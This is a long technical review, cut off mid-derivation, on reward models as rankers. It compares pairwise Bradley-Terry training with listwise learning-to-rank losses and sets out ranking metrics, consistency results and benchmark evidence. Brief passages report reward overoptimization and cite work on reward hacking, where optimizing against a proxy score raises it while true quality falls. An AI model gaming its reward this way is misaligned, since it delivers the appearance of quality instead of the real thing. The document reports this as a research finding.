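# Reward models as rankers: pairwise training, listwise objectives and the metrics that predict policy quality

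## Background: how reward models are trained and used, and how ranking quality is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score estimating how good the response is. Once a large language model has learned to continue text in general, developers use these scores to get responses that people want. They either train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, or have it write several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The language model that produces the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

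A reward model is a ranker because its scores put the responses to a prompt in order, much as a search engine orders documents for a query. Researchers in information retrieval (the study of search) have studied this problem, which they call learning to rank, for decades. Much of their work starts from the observation that mistakes near the top of a list matter more than mistakes near the bottom, since few people read past the first results. Developers mostly train reward models with a loss that doesn't depend on position in the list. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the disagreement centers on how people collect preferences, what the loss penalizes and how the scores are used afterwards.

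### From preferences to a loss

People struggle to score single responses consistently. Two experts may give similar answers quite different marks out of five, and a model trained on those marks learns the inconsistency. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives this as a reason to learn from comparisons instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known version of this method, which was used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The dataset covered some 33,000 prompts.

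The comparisons are noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and members of a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. This disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict individual labels. If two random labelers agree on 72.6% of pairs, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single labeler between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

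To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that a judge prefers i to j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this in a few lines. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

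$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Now let a neural network with parameters θ supply the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ of response y to prompt x, and let each training example consist of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Choosing θ to make the observed choices as likely as possible means minimizing

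$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\right].$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. The size of the gradient determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. It equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, which is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.95 in these cases. Training therefore focuses on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right. Because the gradient depends only on the score gap, it doesn't matter whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful.

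Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss determines how responses to a prompt are ranked but not how scores compare across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

A reward model is usually a trained language model whose next-word prediction layer is replaced with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. Pairs drawn from a ranking of K responses overlap, because each response appears in K−1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single epoch. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this and saved computation, because each response then needed only one forward pass.

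The pairwise loss ignores how much better the chosen response is, although labelers could supply that information. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss that required a larger score gap when labelers had expressed a stronger preference. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank with scale.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N: sample N responses to a prompt from the policy, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were. The distribution of returned responses still moves away from the original, and researchers measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses that the new distribution produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward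 Model Overoptimization*, use the closed form

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

It grows slowly, from about 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000, the largest N tested.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the quantity to maximize is

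$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with β setting the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* derives. Multiply the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total Z(x), so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

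The objective can be rearranged as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*, so it is highest when π equals π* and the divergence is zero. Real training only approximates this optimum. At the optimum, if one response scores β higher than another, training has multiplied its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.7.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change which response it picks. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the gaps between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and widening the gaps among only some responses changes the optimal policy even if the order stays the same. A ranking metric therefore captures everything about a reward model that best-of-N can use, but only part of what reinforcement learning uses.

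In both procedures, the score being optimized is a substitute for true quality. This score is called the proxy reward, while the gold reward is the true quality or a strong model standing in for it. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. They call this overoptimization, and it occurred under both procedures.

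### Verifiable rewards and rubric graders

By 2026, learned reward models supply only part of the reward in a typical training run. For mathematics and code, developers often check answers by program, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks many have turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria for a given prompt, with a language model judging whether a response meets each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

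$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where s is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ its weight. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out the price, a strong dependence on the quality of the judge. The sum is still a proxy reward, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as one.

Developers combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, a rubric judge for research reports, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks without a checkable answer. The reward model is generative, meaning it reasons in text before giving its confidence that a response beats a fixed reference response. The developers trained it with a log-sigmoid loss like the one above, and they convert its confidence into a Bradley-Terry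 win rate.

The best rubric-based generative judges now seem to outperform conventional reward models on benchmarks, although Lambert's textbook describes generative judges as tending to trail them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 84.3 for the strongest open model with a single scalar output. However, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes that a judge that compares two responses is awkward to use as a reward because it gives no independent score for either. *RRC* (2026) works without independent scores by building the reward from the judge's ranking of several responses. Verifiable rewards mostly avoid ranking problems, because a checker that returns only right or wrong doesn't rank the right answers against each other.

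### Responses as search results

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) makes the correspondence with search explicit and derives a policy training method from it. Modern search engines often work in two stages. A retriever encodes the query and each document separately and compares the encodings with a simple product, which is fast enough to cover a whole collection. A reranker then sets the final order by reading the query together with each document the retriever selected, which is slower but more accurate.

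| Search | Language models |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Document collection | All possible responses |
| Retriever | Policy |
| Reranker | Reward model |
| Retrieve, then rerank | Best-of-N |

The closest match is between the reranker and the reward model. Both read their two input texts together, and both end in a linear layer that outputs one number. Jin and colleagues also compare preference training to using a reranker's judgments to train a better retriever, a familiar practice in search.

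Three differences between search ranking and reward modeling matter here. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to rank responses unlike those it was trained on, whereas a document collection doesn't change because a reranker scored it. Someone using a search engine sees a page of results and may read down it, while someone using best-of-N sees only one response. Search companies also have richer labels. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes data in which professional editors gave each document one of five grades, from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect), with an average of 24 documents per query. In the American dataset, fewer than 6% of documents received one of the top two grades. The counterpart in reward modeling is the high-reward tail, the small share of a policy's responses that are truly the best, but preference data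 with two or even nine responses per prompt may contain few of them.

Chapelle and Chang sort training objectives into three families. A pointwise objective computes the loss on one response at a time, for instance as the squared difference between its score and its grade. A pairwise objective computes the loss on two responses to the same prompt and penalizes the wrong order. A listwise objective computes the loss on the whole list of responses, often through the Plackett-Luce model. This model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as a sequence of choices, first the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on.

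The InstructGPT loss is pairwise by these definitions because each of its terms involves only two responses, even though the contractors ranked whole lists. *Foundations of Large Language Models* calls the same kind of sum listwise, so you can't rely on the label alone to know which kind of loss a paper used. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes RankNet, a web-search method from 2005 that fits a logistic function of the score difference to editors' judgments. When those judgments are clear-cut, RankNet's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, up to a scaling of the scores.

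### Measuring a ranking

Suppose a reward model scores n responses to a prompt, with no ties, and the true order is known. Let C be the number of pairs it puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, and Kendall's tau is the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + D}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} = 2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

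Random scores give an accuracy of one half and a tau of zero on average. Every pair counts equally, so with nine responses, swapping either the best two or the worst two lowers accuracy by 1/36.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives its highest score to the truly best response. Mean reciprocal rank is more forgiving. In search it averages, over queries, one divided by the position of the first relevant document. Applied to reward models with the best response as the only relevant one, and with $\text{rank}_q$ as the position of that response in the model's ordering for prompt q, the two metrics over a set Q of prompts are

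$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_q = 1], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}.$$

Neither takes any notice of the order among the other responses. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the standard top-weighted metric, covers the whole list while counting mistakes near the top more heavily. Burges defines it in two steps. If $g_i$ is the true grade of the response in position i, then for the first T positions

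$$\text{DCG@}T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{2^{g_i} - 1}{\log_2(i + 1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}T = \frac{\text{DCG@}T}{\max \text{DCG@}T}.$$

The numerator of each term gives a high grade disproportionately more weight than a middling one, and the denominator reduces that weight for items lower in the list. Dividing the sum of the terms by the highest attainable sum gives a perfect ranking a score of 1.

Burges also notes that metrics such as NDCG are flat almost everywhere as functions of the model's scores and jump where two responses change places, so ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize them. Training has to use a smoother substitute. The Bradley-Terry loss, for example, is a smooth substitute for the number of misordered pairs. Developers also commonly judge the finished reward model by pairwise accuracy. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for agent tasks, argues that accuracy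 is not enough for choosing a reward model because it can hide failures that are critical for optimization.

### Five responses, two rankings

A small example shows how the metrics can give different results. Five responses, A to E, have true grades 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model ranks them B A C D E, and another ranks them A B C E D. Each model's only mistake is swapping two adjacent responses.

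| Metric | B A C D E | A B C E D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 |
| NDCG | 0.862 | 0.998 |

For NDCG, the grades turn into gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the perfect order has a DCG of 21.35. Swapping A and B lowers this to 18.39, while swapping D and E lowers it only to 21.30, so the mistake at the top lowers DCG about 67 times as much. Swapping A and B gives an NDCG of 0.862, which is only about halfway between chance and perfection, because a random order of these five responses averages 0.72. Even the exact reverse of the right order gets 0.51. The size of the penalty is also partly a convention. If the gain were simply the grade, the two models would score 0.950 and 0.994.

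Pairwise accuracy and top-weighted metrics can move in opposite directions. Burges gives an example in which a relevant page at the top of the results drops three places while another relevant page, far down the list, climbs five. The number of misordered pairs falls from thirteen to eleven, but the ranking is worse for anyone who reads only the first few results.

How much the difference between the two models matters depends on how many responses they choose from. Suppose someone draws two of the five responses at random and keeps the one that the model scores higher. Each model has one chance in ten of meeting the pair it misorders, and the mistake lowers the result by one grade, so both lose 0.1 of a grade on average. With three responses drawn, the model that swaps A and B loses 0.3 on average, while the model that swaps D and E loses nothing, since any three responses include something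 better than D and E. With all five drawn, the first model loses a full grade and the second still loses nothing. The two models have the same pairwise accuracy, so in this example it reflects their best-of-2 results well but their best-of-5 results badly.

One view is that pairwise Bradley-Terry training is enough, because a model that has learned the true score differences will order all responses correctly, including the best ones. Others hold that training and evaluation should concentrate on the best responses, since selection and policy training are meant to produce them. A third view is that the optimizer determines which errors matter, so a reward model that is good for best-of-N may be poor for reinforcement learning. These views disagree about whether pairwise training in practice neglects differences among the best responses, whether listwise objectives do better, and which metrics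 predict quality after best-of-N selection and after reinforcement learning.

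## What search research learned about pairwise and listwise losses

Search engineers were already using today's standard reward-model loss in 2005. They soon tried to improve on it by weighting some pairs more than others, computing losses on whole lists, and building smooth versions of NDCG. They also worked out when minimizing a loss leads to the best ranking.

### RankNet and other pairwise losses

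Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained RankNet, a neural network, on pairs of web pages. Each pair comes with a target probability $\bar P_{ij}$ that page i should rank above page j, and the loss is

$$C_{ij} = -\bar P_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_i - s_j}\right),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the model's scores. With a target of 1 this is the Bradley-Terry loss. A target of one half pulls the two scores together, so RankNet can learn from ties, and a target of 0.7 can record that seven judges in ten preferred page i.

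Giving each page a single score can't reproduce every set of target probabilities. If page i beats page j with probability 0.6, and page j beats page k with probability 0.6, the scores imply that page i beats page k with probability 0.69, because the log odds add up. Real judges' preferences needn't follow this rule, and may even be circular, with i preferred to j, j to k and k to i. The scores can then only approximate the targets, and the choice of loss determines which approximation the model learns.

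Other pairwise methods change only the penalty on the score gap t. Chapelle and Chang list RankSVM, which uses max(0, 1 − t), and GBRank, which squares that quantity. All of these methods give every pair the same weight. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) illustrates how this can go wrong. Suppose the correct order is a, b, c, d and the model has swapped b and c. An update that raises b to fix the mistake may lift it past a, which replaces an error in the middle of the list with one at the top.

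The harm needn't last, since a later update on the pair (a, b) will counteract it. A model that can fit every pair at once will end up with the right order however the pairs are weighted. Weights matter when the model can fit some pairs only by getting others wrong, either because it is too small or because the labels conflict.

### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

Gradient descent never uses the value of a loss, only its gradient. Burges, Ragno and Le took advantage of this in LambdaRank, which specifies the gradients directly. At each step the algorithm sorts the responses by their current scores. For every pair in which i is truly better than j, it then pushes the two scores apart with force

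$$|\lambda_{ij}| = \sigma(s_j - s_i)\cdot|\Delta \mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|.$$

The first factor is the RankNet gradient. The second is how much NDCG would change if i and j swapped positions and nothing else moved. Burges notes that replacing NDCG with another metric, such as mean reciprocal rank, requires changing only the second factor.

In the five-response example, swapping A and B at the top changes NDCG about 67 times as much as swapping D and E at the bottom, so LambdaRank pushes that much harder on the first pair when both pairs have the same score gap. When all five responses are in the right order, the four pairs that include A carry 87% of the total weight, compared with 40% under the plain pairwise loss.

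LambdaRank's weights change whenever the order changes, so it isn't obvious that it is minimizing anything. Burges describes an empirical check that moves a trained model's parameters slightly in random directions and measures whether NDCG on a large set of training queries ever rises. If NDCG falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions increase it. Burges reports that LambdaRank reaches points that pass this check. These points are local optima on training data, so the check doesn't show how the model performs on new queries or whether better solutions exist elsewhere.

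LambdaMART uses LambdaRank's gradients to train boosted decision trees, a series of small trees whose outputs are summed, each fitted to correct the ones before it. LambdaRank updates a neural network after each query, while LambdaMART uses the data from all queries to choose each split in a tree. LambdaMART can therefore accept a change that worsens results for some queries if it improves results overall.

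### Losses on whole lists

LambdaRank still works pair by pair, although the weights depend on the whole list. *Learning to rank*, the 2007 paper by Cao and colleagues that introduced ListNet, argues that the list itself should be the unit of training. ListNet turns both the true grades and the model's scores into probability distributions and minimizes the cross-entropy between them. The full version covers every possible ordering, which means 120 orderings for five responses and 3.6 million for ten. Practitioners use a cheaper version that considers only which response comes first:

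$$L_{\text{ListNet}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

with $y_i$ the grade of response i, or some increasing function of it.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed ListMLE, which needs only the true order. It maximizes the probability of that order under the Plackett-Luce model. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the loss is

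$$L_{\text{ListMLE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{k=i}^{n} e^{s_k}}.$$

Each term in the ListMLE formula is the log probability of picking the correct next response from those that remain. With only two responses per prompt, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so ListMLE offers no advantage.

Some listwise losses penalize mistakes near the top of the list more than mistakes lower down, but others do not, as the five responses show. Suppose a model scores them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the order it ranks them. The table shows how much each loss increases when the model swaps two neighboring responses. For LambdaRank, it counts only the term for the misordered pair.

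| Loss | A and B swapped | D and E swapped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all ten pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| ListMLE | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.75 |
| ListNet, first place only | 0.402 | 0.020 | 20 |
| LambdaRank | 0.138 | 0.002 | 67 |

ListMLE penalizes the mistake at the bottom slightly more than the one at the top. Choosing D over E is a step in its product and counts as much as choosing A first. At that last step, no other responses remain to reduce the penalty. ListNet gives much more weight to the top here because the target distribution gives A 64% of the probability and E only 1%.

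*Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* considers the case where only the first k positions matter. The natural way to adapt ListMLE to this case is to stop the product after k choices. With k = 1, swapping A and B raises the loss by 1, but swapping D and E doesn't raise it.

This one-choice loss also has a direct connection to the position of the best response. Write b for that response. The loss is −log $q_b$, and

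$$\frac{1}{q_b} = \sum_j e^{\,s_j - s_b} \ge \text{rank}_b,$$

because b itself contributes exactly 1 to the sum and every response that outscores it contributes more than 1. The loss is therefore at least the logarithm of the best response's rank, and a loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees that the model puts it first. The Bradley-Terry losses on the pairs that include b also limit its rank, but their sum is at least 0.69 for *each* response that outscores b. Falling from first place to second raises that floor by as much as falling from tenth to eleventh. For the one-choice loss the floor rises by 0.69 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second.

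### Smoothing NDCG and pushing errors down

Another approach is to make NDCG itself smooth. The rank of a response is one plus the number of responses that outscore it, so replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function gives an approximate rank that changes gradually with the scores:

$$\widehat{\text{rank}}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{T}\right).$$

Putting this approximate rank into the NDCG formula gives an objective that gradient descent can optimize, but the temperature T is hard to choose. In the model that wrongly ranks B above A, their scores are one point apart. At T = 1, the approximate rank of A is 2.17 instead of 2, and the comparison with B has a usable slope of 0.197. At T = 0.1, the rank is almost exactly right, but the slope is below 0.0005, so training barely corrects the mistake. The objective also isn't convex, so gradient descent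 can settle on a poor solution.

In 2018 Wang and colleagues gave LambdaRank a firmer footing with a framework called LambdaLoss. It treats the ranking as a hidden variable and alternates between sorting by the current scores and lowering a weighted pairwise loss while the weights stay fixed. The framework also suggests better weights. Let d be the distance in positions between two responses, and define

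$$\delta_d = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2 + d)}.$$

For a response in position r, the sum of $\delta_d$ over all the responses above it is $1 - 1/\log_2(1 + r)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. This is the fraction of the response's gain that DCG discounts away. LambdaLoss therefore weights each pair by the difference in gains times $\delta_d$. This weight depends on how far apart the responses are in the ranking, whereas LambdaRank's depends on which positions they occupy. In the five-response example, both swaps involve neighbors, so the ratio between their weights falls from 67 under LambdaRank to 8 under LambdaLoss. Two losses that both target NDCG can therefore differ by a factor of about eight in the relative weight they give a mistake at the top. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two kinds of weight together.

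Push losses concentrate on bad items that rank too high. Rudin's p-norm push, from 2009, works with items labeled simply good or bad. For each bad item k it adds up a penalty ℓ over the good items i, and then raises the total to a power p:

$$L_{\text{push}} = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{bad}} \Big( \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{good}} \ell(s_i - s_k) \Big)^{p}.$$

If ℓ counted misordered pairs, the inner sum would be the number of good items that a bad item outranks. Suppose A and B are good and the other three are bad. The rankings C A B D E and A C D B E each have two misordered pairs, so their losses are equal when p = 1. When p = 4, the first has a loss of 2⁴ = 16 because C outranks both good items, while the second has a loss of 1⁴ + 1⁴ = 2 because C and D each outrank only B. A large p makes training focus on the bad item that outranks the most good ones, and that item may just be mislabeled.

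### When minimizing a loss also optimizes the metric

All of these losses are substitutes for some measure of ranking quality. A loss is consistent with a metric if minimizing the expected loss also brings the metric to its best attainable value. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any scoring function, so it isolates errors that come from the loss itself. Consistency would be easy to achieve if everyone agreed on the order of the responses. Disagreement makes it harder because a loss and a metric can average conflicting labels in different ways.

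Suppose people compare three responses, X, Y and Z, and of every 18 votes, 9 are for X over Z, 5 for Z over X, 3 for Y over Z and 1 for X over Y. The order X, Y, Z contradicts only 5 of the votes, fewer than any other order. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on these votes gives Y a score of 1.32, X a score of 0.79 and Z a score of 0, so the wrong response, Y, comes first. Y scores higher than X because it never loses to Z, while X often does. This indirect evidence outweighs the one vote in 18 that compares X and Y directly.

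The example follows a construction in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* by Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010). Their metric is the total weight of the preferences that a ranking contradicts. Finding the order that minimizes this total is NP-hard in general, so a loss that can be minimized efficiently is unlikely to be consistent with it. They then looked at a low-noise setting, where if X beats Y on balance and Y beats Z on balance, X must beat Z by at least the sum of those two margins. The votes above meet this condition, with net margins of 1, 3 and 4. Duchi and colleagues proved that even in this setting, every loss that sums a convex penalty on score gaps, with larger weights for stronger preferences, can produce the wrong order. RankNet, RankSVM and the Bradley-Terry loss all have this form. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2, doesn't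 solve the problem in general either.

A simpler loss works in the low-noise setting. It is linear in the score gaps, with a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit, and it ranks responses by votes won minus votes lost. In the example, these differences are 5 for X, 2 for Y and −7 for Z, which gives the right order. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) later propose combining many people's preferences before computing the loss.

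How much this matters for pairwise training depends on the preferences. If the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the Bradley-Terry loss is consistent. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the score gap implies the true preference probability, and under this model one set of scores can achieve that for every pair at once. The counterexample requires preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

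In 2012, Lan, Guo and colleagues showed in *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* that the usual pairwise losses, including RankNet's, are consistent with the metric Duchi and colleagues used, under a different assumption about the data. They assume that judges grade whole lists and that, whenever i truly belongs above j, any set of grades that favors i is at least as likely as the same set with the grades of i and j exchanged, and strictly more likely in at least one case. They argue that this assumption is no stronger than the low-noise one, and they admit that nobody knows which of the two holds for real data. For items that are simply good or bad, Balcan, Bansal and colleagues show in *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* that if a classifier's error on pairs is within r of the best possible, the resulting ranking is within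 2r of the best possible on a measure equivalent to pairwise accuracy.

All of these results concern metrics that count pairs. With top-weighted metrics, the best order when judges disagree depends on the details of the metric, so even perfect pairwise training can produce an order that the metric scores lower. For example, if every judge grades a safe response 2, while 30% grade a risky response 4 and the rest grade it 0, the safe response wins 70% of comparisons and Bradley-Terry training puts it first. The safe response's gain under the DCG formula is 3, but the risky response's gain averages 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, so average DCG is higher with the risky one first. Normalization can reverse this result. If these are the only two responses, NDCG is higher on average with the safe one first, because dividing by the best attainable DCG shrinks the risky response's gain when a judge grades it 4.

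For NDCG the general rule is to sort by expected normalized gain. Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, built a pairwise loss that does this:

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j \varphi(s_i - s_j), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{2^{y_i} - 1}{\max \mathrm{DCG}},$$

where φ is a suitable convex, non-increasing penalty. The usual pairwise loss includes a pair only when one response has the better grade. This one includes every pair in both directions and weights each term by the gain of a single response. Averaging over conflicting labels then just replaces each weight with its average, so the minimum follows the order of expected normalized gain. A pairwise loss can therefore be consistent with a top-weighted metric if it has the right weights, which it can compute only from grades. A bare record of who won each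 comparison isn't enough.

Listwise losses are not automatically better than pairwise ones. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, proved that several widely used listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG, and showed how to repair them. Xia and colleagues proved ListMLE consistent, but with a metric that counts a ranking as wrong unless every position is right, so a mistake in last place is as bad as one in first.

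According to Acharyya, Koyejo and Ghosh, in *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting*, the losses that are consistent with NDCG in a strong sense are exactly the Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error. Under any of these losses, the best single prediction for a varying target is its average, and optimizing NDCG requires the average normalized gain. Plain regression on the gains, the simplest pointwise method, is therefore consistent with NDCG. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (2020) proves that, for other ranking metrics too, whenever some convex loss is consistent, a suitable regression is also consistent. With unlimited data and a flexible model, pairwise and listwise losses therefore have no advantage over regression on the right target.

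Buffoni and colleagues show that no weights make their kind of loss consistent with expected reciprocal rank, the official metric of the Yahoo! challenge. This metric models a user who reads down the results until one is satisfactory.

### What the benchmarks showed

Developers have limited data, so they can't tell from the theory which loss works best in practice. Early evidence favored training on pairs over training on single items. Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 pages per query. A RankNet without hidden layers reached an NDCG of 0.477 over the first 15 results. RankProp, which fits a similar network to numerical targets one page at a time, reached 0.460, and the best of three ordinal-regression methods reached 0.454. Adding a hidden layer to RankNet raised its score to 0.488. Only about 1% of the test pages had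 labels, so all these scores are probably too low, but the comparison is otherwise fair.

The case for listwise losses rests on smaller experiments. Xia and colleagues compared ListMLE with ListNet and RankCosine, another listwise method, on OHSUMED, a medical search collection with 106 queries. ListMLE performed best, and for the top result alone it beat RankCosine by more than 5 points of NDCG. They don't list that gap as statistically significant, though they do list some differences from the first five results onward. The test included no pairwise method, so it can't show that listwise losses are better than pairwise ones. On synthetic data, ListMLE ordered 92% of test lists perfectly. ListNet ordered between 77% and 92% perfectly, depending on how the experimenters converted ranks into target scores, so the choice of target mattered more than the choice between the two losses.

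The best-known success for top-weighted training is the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge of 2010. The winning entry in the main track combined eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank neural networks, and two boosted-tree models with a pointwise logistic loss. Ten of the twelve models thus used gradients weighted by a ranking metric, which is good evidence that such gradients are competitive. It's weaker evidence that they caused the win, since the entry also benefited from averaging many models. The margins were also tiny, with the five best entries scoring between 0.466 and 0.469 on expected reciprocal rank.

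Consistent losses brought gains in some tests and none in others. Duchi and colleagues tried their linear loss on 100,000 movie ratings from 943 users. With 160,000 training pairs, its average test loss was 0.461, against 0.474 for both the logistic and the hinge loss. The improvement was only about 3%, but the linear loss did better in all but one of the experimental runs. The ratings satisfied the low-noise condition by construction, and the theory predicts an advantage under that condition. Ravikumar and colleagues report that making listwise losses NDCG-consistent improved results on real data. But Lan and colleagues point out that in Buffoni and colleagues' experiments, an inconsistent weighted version of RankSVM could beat the consistent loss on NDCG itself.

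Later comparisons with neural networks suggest that the loss was often not the main limit on rankers' performance. In 2021 Qin and colleagues at Google found that, on standard benchmarks, recently published neural rankers were well behind the best public implementation of LambdaMART, which the papers introducing those rankers had mostly overlooked. Better handling of the input features, among other changes, let neural rankers match LambdaMART. The same comparison included LambdaMART from two software libraries. Their NDCG scores on Microsoft's largest public web-search dataset differed by about five points, although both nominally used the same algorithm and loss. That difference is three times the gap between RankNet and RankProp in 2005.

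## The case that pairwise training is enough

The case for plain Bradley-Terry training is that a reward model with the right scores ranks every response correctly, including those at the top. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons connect the responses, maximum likelihood recovers those scores, up to one constant per prompt.

### From preference probabilities to a ranking

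Suppose people prefer response i to response j with probability P, and the model predicts probability Q. The expected loss on this pair is the entropy of P, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between P and Q, which is zero only when Q equals P. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this decomposition to show why the true scores minimize the expected loss. Score gaps add up, so comparisons of i with j and of j with k also determine the gap between i and k, even if nobody compared those two directly.

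Giving some pairs more weight doesn't change this minimum. So if the premises hold and data are plentiful, concentrating on the top of the list doesn't help.

The first premise is that the Bradley-Terry preference model is correct. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to it. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which happens if the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a model Thurstone proposed in 1927. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common objections to the Bradley-Terry model, including that human preferences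 can be circular, that the other options available may affect a judgment, and that a single number can't keep helpfulness and safety separate.

These objections are less damaging than they look, because the order can come out right even when the probabilities don't. Suppose the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the policy π, and the model can give every response any score. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score s(y) to zero gives

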